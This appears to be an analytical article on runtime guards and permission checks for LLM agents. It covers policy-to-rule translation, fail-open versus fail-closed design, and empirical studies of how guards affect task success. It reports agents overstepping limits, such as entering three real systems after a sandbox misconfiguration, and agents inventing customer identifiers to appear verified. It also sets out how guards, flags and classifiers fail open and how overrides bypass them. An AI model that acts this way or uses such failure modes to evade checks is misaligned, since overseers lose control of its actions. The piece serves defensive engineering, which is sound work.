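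All of these controls depend on someone setting them up correctly. Assaraf describes a cybersecurity test in which a configuration error gave an agent internet access, and the agent entered three real systems before it recognised the mistake and stopped. The missing controls he lists include network isolation and a set of permitted targets, neither of which requires judging what the agent intended.

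### What a fixed rule cannot decide

Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that a program can decide from the call and the current state. A program often can't tell from these whether the user meant this particular action. Suppose a customer has two business-class trips to Chicago, both eligible for cancellation, and asks the agent to cancel "the Chicago one". If the agent picks the wrong trip, the guard correctly finds that it is eligible and allows the call.

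Asking the customer to confirm helps, but the rule has to define what counts as confirmation, including whether a yes to a plan with three changes confirms each of them. In Yu and colleagues' airline test, the same behaviour by the unguarded agent had a violation rate of 66.3% under a strict reading of the confirmation clause and 36.8% under a more permissive one.

Yu and colleagues also found the opposite problem, where a rule blocks something the user wanted. In a banking simulation, their guard allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or had paid before. One user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the guard refused because the recipient's account number appeared only in that file. A looser rule would have allowed the payment, but it would also have allowed payments to any account number that appeared in a file. The guard can't determine from the request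 "pay this bill" whether the user had checked the account number.

In other cases the policy is incomplete or ambiguous. Cao found 17 such points in the airline and shop policies, 15 of them in the airline's. For example, the airline forbids changes to basic economy flights but allows basic economy customers to upgrade their cabin. The policy does not specify whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight. A later version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, permitted this workaround in one task and refused it in another, without changing the policy. A programmer cannot translate the clause into code correctly until the airline decides whether to allow the workaround.

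### Translating a policy into rules

Even a clear policy can be mistranslated when a language model turns it into formal rules. Companies may want to use a model for this because their policies are long and they have few people who can write such rules. But Dantas and colleagues cite a figure that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language correctly expressed the meaning of the original text.

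*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tests how well language models translate puzzles from English into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The puzzles involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. A PDDL description gives the starting situation and the goal, and a separate program finds the steps. GPT-4o's output was valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases and described a solvable puzzle in 94.4%, but it described the right puzzle in only 24.8%. Gemma 2 27B reached 34.2% after extra training on the task. A mistranslated guard rule poses the same danger, because it can load without errors and run for months while enforcing something other than the policy.

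The percentages are probably a poor guide to how today's guards perform, because the models date from 2024 and were tested on puzzles, not company policies. Many of the mistakes were also errors of form. The models kept adding type labels that the puzzles did not use, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored those labels. Dantas and colleagues are cautious about the field as a whole, and rate the evidence for seven of their nine main claims as very low in certainty.

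Yu and colleagues' experiment is closer to real use. As written, 36.7% of the 79 rules their model drafted from the airline policy could not have worked, nor could 13.2% of the 53 it drafted from the shop policy. The model turned the instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool for unauthenticated users, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. Another rule would have required the customer's approval before the agent checked a flight's status. A more powerful model made fewer such errors, but six of its 91 draft rules still depended on information that the tool call does not contain.

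Software can catch many such defects by comparing each rule with the tool descriptions, as Yu and colleagues' compiler does. Yu and colleagues also tested the finished rules on recordings of an agent working without a guard. In a trial domain, they found a rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in runs where the agent had done its task correctly.

Rules that are too lax are harder to find, because they refuse nothing and so nobody complains. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules, its rules for code caught 87.26% of the risky cases. Some of the misses occurred because the rules protected only the sensitive files that appeared in the examples. In a driving test, o1 turned a speed limit for fog and rain into a rule that applied only in the fast lane. A restatement of the airline policy in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use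 in Black-box LLMs* (2026) similarly allows an economy passenger to cancel if she bought insurance, but omits the condition that the insurance must cover her reason. That text was an instruction for an agent, but a guard with the same omission would let every insured customer cancel because she had changed her plans. Replaying legitimate work would not reveal the error, since the guard would refuse none of it. The airline would need test cases that the guard ought to reject, such as an insured passenger who no longer feels like going.

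## What should happen when the guard itself fails?

Even a correct rule prevents nothing while the guard that applies it is broken. In *A Warning That Doesn't Block Is a Bug*, a programmer describes a script that searched code for passwords and confidential text before each commit, the step that saves a change to a project's history. The script got its search patterns from a helper program, which returned nothing when a software library it needed was missing. The script treated the empty reply as an empty list of patterns, so it searched for nothing and let the commit through. It printed a message about the missing library, but nobody noticed.

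The computer had three copies of Python, the software that ran the helper. The usual copy had the library, so the script worked in ordinary sessions and failed only in sessions that used a different copy.

### How guards fail

Suppose the car-rental firm puts a guard on its agent's booking cancellations. The guard could let a bad cancellation through without ever misjudging one:

| Failure | If the guard fails open | If the guard fails closed |
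|---|---|---|
| Exception: the guard's code crashes on a booking with no creation date | The agent cancels that booking unchecked | Nobody can cancel that booking through the agent until someone fixes the code or the record |
| Timeout: the verdict arrives too late | Cancellations go unchecked whenever the guard is slow | The agent gets a refusal and may have to try again |
| Outage: the server that runs the guard is down | Every cancellation runs unchecked | Every cancellation stops |
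| Unreadable answer: a model acting as the guard replies "probably fine, but" | The reply counts as approval | The reply counts as a refusal, even if the model would have approved |
| Missing policy file: the guard has no rules to apply | No rule forbids anything, so everything runs | Everything stops until someone restores the file |
| Warning that halts nothing: the guard flags a bad cancellation | The software records the flag and cancels the booking | The flag stops the cancellation |

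In the last row, the guard works but the software that receives its warning is faulty. An exception usually affects one kind of call, while an outage or a missing policy file affects every call. Reddy and colleagues designed their airline guards to fail open on exceptions.

To fail closed, the surrounding software must be able to tell a broken guard from one that found nothing wrong. The programmer's rebuilt scanner sends a success marker with its results, and a commit goes ahead only if the marker is present. The scanner also blocks commits if its settings are missing, unreadable or meant for a different version.

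### When is failing closed cheaper?

Let p be the chance that an action is dangerous, H the harm it does if it runs, C the cost of blocking a harmless action, and a the chance that the guard is working. While the guard works, it makes no difference how it would fail. While it is broken, failing open lets dangerous actions run, at an expected cost of pH per action. Failing closed blocks harmless actions instead, at an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Averaged over all actions, failing open therefore costs more by this amount:

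(1 − a)[pH − (1 − p)C]

Failing closed is better when this is positive, which means when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently:

H > C(1 − p)/p

Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and blocking a harmless one costs $5 of an employee's time. The threshold for H is then about $50,000. A mistaken $200 refund falls far below it, but the loss of a production database could easily exceed it.

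The guard's reliability, a, affects how much money is at stake but not whether failing closed or failing open is cheaper. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the guard works 99.9% of the time, about ten actions a day occur while the guard is broken. Failing closed costs about $50 a day. Failing open costs an expected $1,000 a day if a dangerous action does $1 million of damage, but only $10 if it does $10,000.

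Using one value of p for all of an agent's actions is also misleading. Looking up a booking is almost never dangerous, but perhaps one deletion in 100 is. At that rate, the threshold for deletions falls to about $500, so during an outage the firm might block deletions and let lookups continue.

### When failures and dangers come together

The guard is often more likely to fail on a dangerous action than on a harmless one, contrary to what the formula assumes. An unusual command is more likely to do damage and to confuse the software that interprets it. Engineers also make risky repairs during outages, when the guard's own server may be down. Someone who wants a forbidden action to run also has a reason to make the guard fail.

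If the guard is k times as likely to fail on a dangerous action as on a harmless one, the threshold for H falls by a factor of k. With k = 50, it drops from about $50,000 to about $1,000. Conversely, a guard that fails mainly under the load of routine weekday bookings is more likely to be down when actions are harmless, which raises the threshold.

The formula also assumes that the guard stays broken for the same length of time whether it fails open or closed. A guard that fails closed stops people's work, so somebody complains, but one that fails open may go unnoticed, as the password scanner did. If a blocked team repairs the guard within an hour but an open failure lasts a week, the $50,000 threshold falls to about $300.

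C can change too. Refusing one action for five minutes may cost $5, but stopping every agent in a company for a day could cost far more per action. This is the main reason not to fail closed everywhere.

### An experiment on flags that stop nothing

*Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Yuhang Wang, 2026) tested how much it matters that a safety warning stops the agent. The agents wrote a plan, used the same model to check it for safety problems, and then revised it. Wang planted one harmful step in each plan and put it back after every revision. In one condition, the software recorded any safety flag and carried on, while in the other, any flag ended the run. Both conditions used the same checker and the same planted step.

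The tasks included managing email, files and personal finances. Two models judged whether the final plan achieved the planted goal. A halted run counted as a failed attack. The judges agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

In a pooled set of about 200 runs per condition, the attack succeeded 48.3% of the time when the software only recorded flags and 10.8% when a flag ended the run. Wang attributes all the remaining successes to open-weight models, which anyone can download, in runs where flags never triggered a halt. In a separate test of five closed models, stopping on a flag cut attack success rates from between 26.4% and 58.0% to between 0% and 2.0%. Stopping on a flag also halted 1.6% of harmless tasks.

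Results varied more in larger tests. Across 200 tasks, the overall success rate fell from 58.0% to 5.3%, but the rate for Grok-4.3 stayed at 31.7%. On AgentDojo, an independent benchmark, the rate for Grok-4 stayed at 47.3%. In both cases the software could not parse the models' flags. The guard failed open because its rule was "stop if there is a flag", which let unreadable answers through. A fail-closed rule, "continue only if the checker clearly approves", would have blocked them.

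The stricter rule would stop more harmless work, because checkers often give hedged or contradictory verdicts. Wang trained a small model to interpret them. When verdicts were ambiguous, attacks succeeded 15.0% of the time with fixed parsing rules, 2.63% with an untrained model given suitable instructions, and 0.71% with the trained one. But the trained model halted every harmless task that received one type of ambiguous verdict.

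Wang's theory fits the results poorly. The checker caught about 71% of planted steps, so under the theory attacks should succeed nearly 100% of the time when the software ignores flags and at least 29% of the time when it obeys them. The actual success rates were 48.3% and 10.8%. The paper presents these as confirmation, although the first is far below 100% and the second is below the predicted minimum. Many attacks probably failed for other reasons, such as the agent dropping the harmful step. But the comparison between the two conditions doesn't depend on the theory, and it is good evidence that flags prevent many more attacks when they stop the run.

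The effect may not be as large for honest mistakes. Wang deliberately inserted the harmful steps, whereas an agent that misunderstands a task may repeat the misunderstanding when it checks its own plan. The paper is also a single-author preprint. Its claim that no deployed framework stops an agent in response to a flag is too broad, because Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, both refuse actions that their reviewers reject.

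### The case against closing everywhere

A guard that stops everything when it breaks can do more damage than the danger it exists to prevent. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, had an outage of this kind on 18 November 2025. Its Bot Management component scores how likely each request is to come from an automated program, and customers use the scores to block bots.

Cloudflare (2025) reports that its engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC. A query that builds a data file for Bot Management then began to return duplicate entries. Bot Management normally used about 60 features, the traits by which it recognises bots, but the duplicates pushed the file past the component's limit of 200. The component crashed, and Cloudflare's newer traffic software sent visitors error pages. The first errors appeared at 11:28 on the company's timeline, and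 most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Cloudflare called it its worst outage since 2019.

Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Those who used the scores to block bots turned away many real visitors, while those who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. A placeholder value can therefore make a guard fail open for one customer and closed for another.

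By the formula, failing open is the better choice here. Even if unwanted bots made 30% of requests, failing closed would be better only if a bot's visit did more than 2.3 times as much harm as turning away a real visitor. That seems unlikely for most public websites.

The same outage also disrupted Cloudflare Access, which checks people's logins to companies' internal applications. Existing sessions continued, but people who could not log in got an error page instead of the application. Blocking them was the right way for a login check to fail, since the alternative was to admit people without knowing who they were.

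A month later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) concluded that the failure of Bot Management should not have dropped traffic by default. By May 2026 the company had reviewed how its important products fail. According to Cloudflare (2026), a product that receives unreadable settings now keeps using the last ones that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". If it has none, it fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than no service, and Bot Management fails open. Cloudflare's own assessment is that these changes would have prevented the November outage, which is plausible.

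A guard for an agent could also fail stale, meaning that it keeps using yesterday's policy file if it can't read today's. That avoids both stopping all work and running without rules. But the old file lacks any prohibition added since, perhaps in response to an accident. Failing stale also doesn't help when the reviewer is a model on a server that is down, because an old verdict on one action doesn't show that a new action is safe.

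### What Claude Code and Codex do

Claude Code has two kinds of check, one that fails open by default and one that fails closed. The first is a hook, a user-supplied check that Claude Code runs at set points, such as before each shell command. According to Anthropic's documentation, the command usually goes ahead if the hook crashes, is missing or times out. Even exit code 1, which programs conventionally return when they fail, does not block the command, because the hook has to return 2. Since version 2.1.295, users have been able to make many hooks fail closed by setting `onFailure` to `"block"`.

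By default, a failed hook doesn't stop the command, but the command still goes through Claude Code's usual permission checks, which may prompt the user or block it. Those checks may not cover the rule the hook was meant to enforce.

The second check is auto mode, in which another model, called the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user, mainly shell commands and network requests. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code denies an action if the classifier gives no verdict or an answer that the software can't parse. It seems to do the same in an outage, since Anthropic lists an error message for when the classifier's model is temporarily unavailable and auto mode cannot determine whether the action is safe.

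The classifier can also fail when a conversation is too long for it to process. Claude Code fails closed in this case too.

After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code normally goes back to asking the user. If a run has no way to ask anyone, the action stays blocked and the agent carries on with the rest of its work. This prevents an unchecked action, but the user may return to an unfinished task.

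Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections it can reach. When it needs to go beyond those limits, a separate reviewer agent can decide in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex reports a timeout separately from a refusal, and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. This distinction is useful because the agent should look for a safer plan after a refusal but may only need to try again after a timeout.

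That documentation doesn't specify whether the action can run after a timeout. An early change to Codex's code, *Add guardian approval MVP*, made the reviewer fail closed on a timeout, a failed start, a malformed answer or any other review error. Codex probably still works this way, but OpenAI may have changed it since.

With the sandbox, failing closed blocks far fewer actions. OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of internal use covers 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. If the reviewer had been down, failing closed would have blocked all 720, about 7% of the total, including the 713 it would have approved. If the seven denied actions were the only dangerous ones, failing closed would be worthwhile whenever a dangerous action did more than about 100 times as much harm as a needless block. If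 a needless block costs $5, that means a dangerous action would have to cost more than about $500.

### Emergency overrides

People sometimes need a way past a guard that has failed closed. Engineers call this a "break-glass" procedure, after the glass cover on a fire alarm. Cloudflare's procedure lets certain people raise their own access rights to make urgent repairs.

Cloudflare found its procedures inadequate in the November outage and again in the outage of 5 December 2025. Both times, its security systems kept engineers from the tools they needed to fix the fault. The company protects its own systems with its own products, so a failure in those products can also block the repair. An override therefore has to work without the guard it bypasses.

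Before these outages, only a handful of people could use Cloudflare's emergency routes, and those routes reached few tools. The company then built backup routes for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff took part in a drill on 7 April 2026. Wider access should speed up repairs, but it also gives more people a way to bypass the checks when there is no emergency.

An override makes sense when C has risen sharply. If blocking a repair step prolongs an outage at a cost of $10,000, and the step has a 1% chance of being dangerous, running it is the cheaper choice unless it could do more than $990,000 of harm. The calculation is different for someone who is merely tired of refusals. *A Warning That Doesn't Block Is a Bug* attributes much routine bypassing to false alarms. Git has an option that skips the check, and each false block makes people more likely to use it.

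The programmer responded by adding a narrow exception for legitimate work, which is recorded in the project's history so that others can review it later. Searches for passwords allow no exceptions.

Codex's override is narrow too. The user can approve one recently denied action, for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer is shown the approval but can still refuse. The override suits a mistaken refusal better than an outage, because the retry needs a working reviewer. In an outage, the user could switch back to approving actions personally.

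Claude Code lets an administrator install hooks that ordinary users can't turn off. A company could also make overrides expire after an hour, prevent the agent from using them, and record each use. If staff need an override every week, the guard probably blocks too much or breaks too often.

### Breaking a guard on purpose

A firm can find out how its guard fails by breaking it deliberately. For Claude Code hooks, Anthropic suggests setting `onFailure` to `"block"`, leaving the hook's script missing, and asking the agent to run `ls`, which only lists files. Claude Code should refuse to run the command, which it would run without the setting. The test doesn't need a dangerous command because a guard that fails closed blocks harmless ones too.

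Removing the guard's script tests only one kind of failure. The firm can also make the guard wait beyond its time limit, disconnect its server, feed it a malformed answer and rename its policy file. To test whether a warning stops an action, the firm has to propose one that the guard should flag, preferably against a disposable database, and then check that the data is still there as well as that the warning appeared.

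These tests should use the installed guard in the sessions where people work. The password scanner would have passed them in any session that used the right copy of Python. After rebuilding the scanner, the programmer tried real commits in real projects, including some it should block and some it should allow. AI reviewers had already found five ways an earlier version failed open, and the programmer turned each into a permanent automated test.

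A guard that blocks commands when it fails in a test can later let them through because of an unrelated change. On a Windows computer without the command-line program Git Bash, a failed Claude Code hook can block a command even if the user never set `onFailure`. After someone installs Git for Windows, which includes Git Bash, the same failed hook can let the command through.

Between full tests, the programmer runs a health check at installation and at the start of each working day. It confirms that the scanner's settings load, its search patterns work, commits trigger it, and the installed copy matches the original. If the scanner fails silently again, the fault should last no more than a working day.

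## Does blocking single actions make the whole task safer?

When a working guard blocks an action, it prevents that action's harm but leaves the customer's task unfinished. The agent may then find a permitted way to complete the task, give up, or make a different mistake. The results of two studies from 2026 seem to conflict. Reddy and colleagues' guards raised the share of airline tasks that an agent completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%. In *The Verifier Tax*, by Sah, Sah and colleagues, a checker caught 94% of one agent's forbidden actions, but in most tests agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely.

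### Four guards at an airline

Reddy and colleagues used the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a request, and the benchmark compares the final database with the correct one. The agent was gpt-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model. It attempted every task five times without guards and five times with four guards, for 250 runs in each condition. The guards checked cancellations, baggage changes, changes to the number of passengers, and whether the agent had read a record before changing it.

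The agent succeeded in 74 runs without guards and 105 with them, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 new random seeds, the numbers that set the chance elements of a run, and found a gain of 12.3 points. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from a lucky set of runs. But they used the same 50 tasks, so the result doesn't show that the guards would help as much with new ones.

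The guards also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it got right on all five attempts from 8.0% to 26.0%. Consistency matters because an agent at a real airline gets one attempt per customer. The airline would usually not know to try again, because 78% of the observed failures produced no error message.

An agent can complete more tasks when software blocks some of its actions, partly because the correct response to many of these customers is to refuse. *PolicyGuard* (2026) puts 24 of the 50 airline tasks in this category. If the agent tries to cancel an ineligible booking and a guard stops it, the database stays correct and the agent can still pass. Without the guard, the cancellation goes through and the run fails. In the other 26 tasks, the agent has to change something, so a block only helps if the agent then makes the right change.

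### Where the gain came from

A guard can only affect a run in which it blocks something. Reddy and colleagues therefore separated the 26 tasks in which a guard blocked at least one call from the 24 in which none did. (The match with *PolicyGuard*'s 24 and 26 is a coincidence, since the two divisions measure different things.) Success rose by 19.2 points in the 26 tasks with blocks, from 13.8% to 33.1%, and by 5.0 points in the other 24. Weighting each gain by its share of the tasks gives the overall result:

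(26/50) × 19.2 + (24/50) × 5.0 ≈ 12.4

The guards did nothing in the 24 tasks, so the rise there was presumably due to chance, and its confidence interval (−5.0 to +14.2) includes zero. The guards would then account for about 10 of the 12.4 points.

A stronger agent, gpt-5.2, showed a similar pattern, with its overall success rate rising from 61.2% to 71.6%. In the 18 tasks where a guard blocked something, its success rate rose from 33.3% to 66.7%, and in the other 32 it fell by 2.5 points. Reddy and colleagues did not replicate this result, and the confidence interval for the overall gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, so the true gain could be close to zero. The stronger model still made calls that broke the rules, and a guard blocked at least one call in 43 of 250 runs.

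The four guards differed greatly in accuracy. In their audit, Reddy and colleagues found no mistakes among the cancellation guard's 161 blocks or the passenger guard's nine, but the baggage guard was right only 5% of the time.

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation guard produced almost all of the gain, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the guard was accurate. When they removed guards one at a time from a larger set of five, success fell by only 2 points without the cancellation guard and rose by 3 to 6 points without any one of the others. Even removing the passenger guard, which had made no mistakes, seemed to help. Chance alone apparently moves results by several points, so these comparisons are too noisy to show how much each guard contributed.

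### Where guards made no difference

If the gain comes from stopping silent violations, guards should add little where no such violations occur. Reddy and colleagues tested this in two other settings. One was the benchmark's online shop, where the tools check most rules themselves. Guards did not improve success there.

The other was a set of 200 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models call tools. Most bad calls in these tasks return an error. The guard only checked that the requested tool existed, and it never blocked a call. The success rate was 52.5% without the guard and 51.0% with it. This is a weak test of the prediction, because the guard couldn't help or harm without blocking anything.

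The gain depends just as much on the choice of tasks. The same guards produced a gain of 30.0 points instead of 12.4 on eight airline tasks that Reddy and colleagues had picked for their many silent violations. The gain should be much smaller than either figure for a company whose agent seldom attempts anything forbidden.

Other guards have given similar results on the same benchmark. Yu and colleagues found that their guard made the agent more reliable on the airline tasks, and no less reliable where it never blocked anything. On the shop tasks, its effects were slightly negative and not statistically significant. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) also tested a guard on the airline tasks and examined ten pairs of runs in which the agent passed without the guard and failed with it. In six of those pairs, the guard had refused nothing, so the failure was random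 variation. These experiments make it more credible that guards help with this airline's policy, but they are not evidence about other businesses.

### Completing a task safely

An agent can reach the right result in the wrong way. Suppose the car-rental firm's agent changes a booking as the customer asked but never checks her identity. The database ends up correct, so τ²-bench's comparison of databases would not reveal the problem. Sah and colleagues therefore measured the safe success rate, which is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule:

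safe success rate = (1/n) × Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs. Rᵢ is 1 if run i ended with the correct database and 0 otherwise, and Vᵢ is 1 if the agent broke at least one safety rule during that run. If the rental agent completes 60 of 100 requests correctly but skips the identity check in 15 of those 60, its success rate is 60% and its safe success rate is 45%. A run with even one violation doesn't count as a safe success, no matter how many other violations a guard prevented.

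Sah and colleagues ran 2,970 episodes of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks. They used two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the simplest arrangement, the agent's tool calls ran unchecked. In the strictest, the same model filled three roles, planning the next step, proposing an action, and checking that action against safety rules before it ran. If the checker refused, the agent received the reason and could try again.

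| Agent and business | Success, unchecked | Safe success, unchecked | Success, checked | Safe success, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was close to zero with or without the checker, and checking did not lower it in any of the four rows. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this checker failed to make weak agents safe, but it does not suggest that blocking made them less safe.

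### How the checked agents still broke the rules

The 94% figure comes from one model, GPT-OSS-20B, in one business, the shop. The model's most common violation was inventing identifiers, such as customer or order numbers. In one run, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up a placeholder name and postcode. The simulated shop accepted them, and the agent carried on as if it had verified the customer. An audit found invented or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of this model's shop episodes, so at most 6.3% could have counted as safe successes.

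The checker was unlikely to stop this because it was instructed to approve tools that search for a customer's identity, which the agent needs to verify anyone. Yu and colleagues' experiment had the opposite problem, since a rule blocked the authentication tools. A better rule would allow the search but require the details in it to come from the customer. Sah and colleagues propose a similar rule, a fixed check that every identifier in a tool call appeared earlier in the session.

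The 94% figure probably excludes most of the invented identifiers. If the checker had caught 94 of every 100 and nearly every shop episode still had a violation, there would have been thousands of refusals in the shop alone, but the entire study recorded about 2,400 refusals or unbroken runs of refusals. The audit may also have been strict, because it counted identifiers that did not come from the database, which might include an order number that a customer typed correctly.

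Sah and colleagues attribute the low safe success rate largely to agents' failure to recover after a refusal. Their figures suggest that refusals were a smaller problem than the agents' general weakness. Agents succeeded in 18.7% of episodes with a refusal and no tool error, compared with 21.3% of episodes with neither. The rate fell to 7.7% in episodes with both, though those may also have been the hardest tasks.

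The three-role agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, as the unchecked ones. Some of the increase came from planning, which Sah and colleagues added together with the checker. A guard made of fixed rules, like Reddy and colleagues', doesn't call a model, although the agent may still need extra calls to respond to a refusal.

### How certain is the evidence?

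Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax" for the extra computing and longer conversations. Dantas and colleagues, who survey 38 studies of safety rules for agents, use the term for the gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely. They also list "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate) among the field's nine principal claims, explaining that agents look for another unsafe route when a guard blocks the first. The table above doesn't support this claim. Sah and colleagues also saw invented identifiers in unchecked agents, so blocking can't have been the original cause of those inventions.

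Dantas and colleagues warn readers not to rely on the verifier-tax claim. They graded each claim with GRADE, a system from medical research that rates how close a reported figure is likely to be to the true one. In their version, every claim starts at "high" and drops one level for each of four possible problems it has: limitations in the studies, conflicting results, a setting unlike real use, and imprecision, such as having only one study. The verifier-tax claim has three of these problems and ends at "very low", which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

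Six of the other eight claims have the same grade, including some that favour guards, such as the claim that runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformity in closed domains. Only two claims are graded "moderate". The first is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, and the second is that language models usually write logical formulas with valid syntax. No claim is graded "high". GRADE normally starts observational studies at "low", so a stricter reader would put every rating one level lower.

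The survey's main search ended on 29 May 2026, before Reddy and colleagues' experiment appeared. By the same criteria, their result would probably also get a low or very low grade. They report confidence intervals and a replication, but the gain comes from one simulated business and agents made by one company.

### The cost of refusals in a simulation

A guard can also leave an agent with no permitted way to reach its goal. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened in a simulated military medical evacuation. An agent had to send a casualty's record to a medical facility. The rules limited which facilities could receive records with identifying details, and required someone in command to authorise the release.

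In most of the runs, the agent was a simple script, so the same situations could be repeated with and without a guard. The script had the travel times but not the release rules, and headed for the fastest facility. If the guard refused because of the destination, the script tried the next facility. If authorisation was missing, the script requested it. Across 400 episodes, the guard reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 77.0% to zero, while deliveries fell from 100% to 85.0%. The guard added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning.

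The guard raised the script's safe success rate from 23% to 85%. Without the guard, the script delivered every record but broke a rule in 77% of episodes.

In 79 of the 400 episodes, the simulation offered no compliant route. The script gave up in 60 of them. In the other 19, the record probably had no identifying details, so the release rules did not apply. Kekatos and colleagues report that 80.5% of the episodes with a refusal ended in a compliant delivery, and that the script gave up only when no compliant facility was reachable. The simulation is a reasonable test of the guard, but we can learn little from it about language models, which don't follow a recovery plan that a programmer wrote.

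Kekatos and colleagues also tried a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, in place of the script. In 12 harmless episodes with the guard on, the guard blocked an average of 4.6 calls per episode. The model had reached a forbidden state only once in 12 similar episodes without the guard, so most of the blocked calls were in episodes that would have ended without a violation. Twelve episodes are too few for a reliable rate. The model could often plan around a blocked call, but each one took time.

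A guard reduces success on harmless tasks more when a company's permissions leave out something that ordinary work requires. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which agents had permission to read a customer's records but not to change anything. Success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom part of the test, where those tasks required no changes, success stayed the same. The guard worked as designed in both cases, but the permissions suited only the telecom tasks.

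### Why the results differ

The headline figures of the airline and verifier-tax studies measure different things. Reddy and colleagues' 42.0% is ordinary success, which includes any run that breached procedure but ended with the right database. They did not report a safe success rate, which may be lower. Comparing their 42.0% with Sah and colleagues' figures of under 5% therefore does not show that one guard was eight times as good.

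The rules also differed in how well software could check them. An airline's database records when a customer made a booking and which fare she bought, so a fixed rule can correctly decide most cancellations. Sah and colleagues asked a language model to enforce the rules, and the most common violation occurred at a step that the model had instructions to approve.

Guards also help less when agents rarely cause the damage that guards prevent. Sankar and colleagues tested five models from the Qwen family on τ²-bench's airline, shop and telecom tasks. When they replayed the unguarded runs, they found at least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 episodes, that had executed and changed something. With the guard, there were none. But the average success rate, already 72.7% without the guard, did not rise when it was added. Preventing those changes may still be worthwhile, since one wrong refund can cost more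 than several unfinished conversations.

How the agent responds to a refusal also matters. Kekatos and colleagues' script always had a sensible next step, while gpt-4o-mini failed one airline task all five times because it kept triggering the same refusal. For language models, part of the difference may come from the information in the refusal.

### What should happen after a refusal?

#### Giving a reason

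Reddy and colleagues' guards returned a reason with every refusal, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the block from that of the explanation. Sankar and colleagues tested the two separately and found that average success fell from 72.7% without a guard to 68.9% when agents were told only that the call had not run. When agents were also told which rule the call broke and given a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm, success was 70.9%, and they recovered 48 blocked actions, up from 34 without the explanation.

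Explanations helped four of the five models, but the largest did worse with them, falling from 75.9% to 71.2%. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so that drop could be chance. A company should still test its refusal messages with the model it uses.

A good error message often has to name the next step as well as the problem. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) compared messages for several kinds of failure in MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools. When an agent lacked a permission or had reached a usage limit and the message gave only the cause, the agent stopped without fixing the problem in at least 89% of trials. For a missing permission, "Please re-authorize to continue" led to recovery in 28% of trials, and naming the login tool raised this to 53%. Removing a mistaken terminal command from one message raised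 recovery by 37.5 percentage points on average.

The wording of the message mattered much less when the agent had made a mistake in its own call, such as using the wrong unit. Recovery differed by no more than four points between messages. Careful wording therefore probably helps more in guards that check permissions than in guards that check the format of a call.

*What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) reports that small models could fail to repair a call even when the refusal contained all the information they needed, possibly because the failed call stays in the conversation and the model copies it. *PolicyGuard* removes the blocked call from the conversation and returns a remedy in its place. A company that does this should keep its own log of blocked calls, or it will lose the evidence it needs to audit the guard.

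Software can sometimes correct the call itself. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend another 70, the software can suggest 40. Sankar and colleagues' program searches for such changes and proves that the new call is permitted. It repaired 88 of 252 recorded refusals caused by a wrong value, typically in two milliseconds. They have not yet used it with a working agent. Somebody also has to specify which changes preserve what the user wanted, since a payment of 40 may be permitted but won't cover a bill of 70.

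#### Stopping

An agent that keeps receiving the same refusal should eventually stop. Sah and colleagues' software instead took the riskier option of running the last proposal after three refusals at one step, so that the conversation could continue. This happened in only 28 episodes, and in those the checker had returned the same reason all three times. Sah and colleagues calculated that ending these episodes as failures would have reduced the number of successful tasks by just one. Letting repeatedly refused actions through therefore gained almost nothing, and the rule would be especially bad for deletions or payments.

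An agent should usually try again after a temporary fault, but many don't. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), when a temporary error appeared in an ordinary tool message, five of six open models retried the call at most 37% of the time. A guard that can't reach its own server should report the failure clearly, or the agent may abandon a permitted action.

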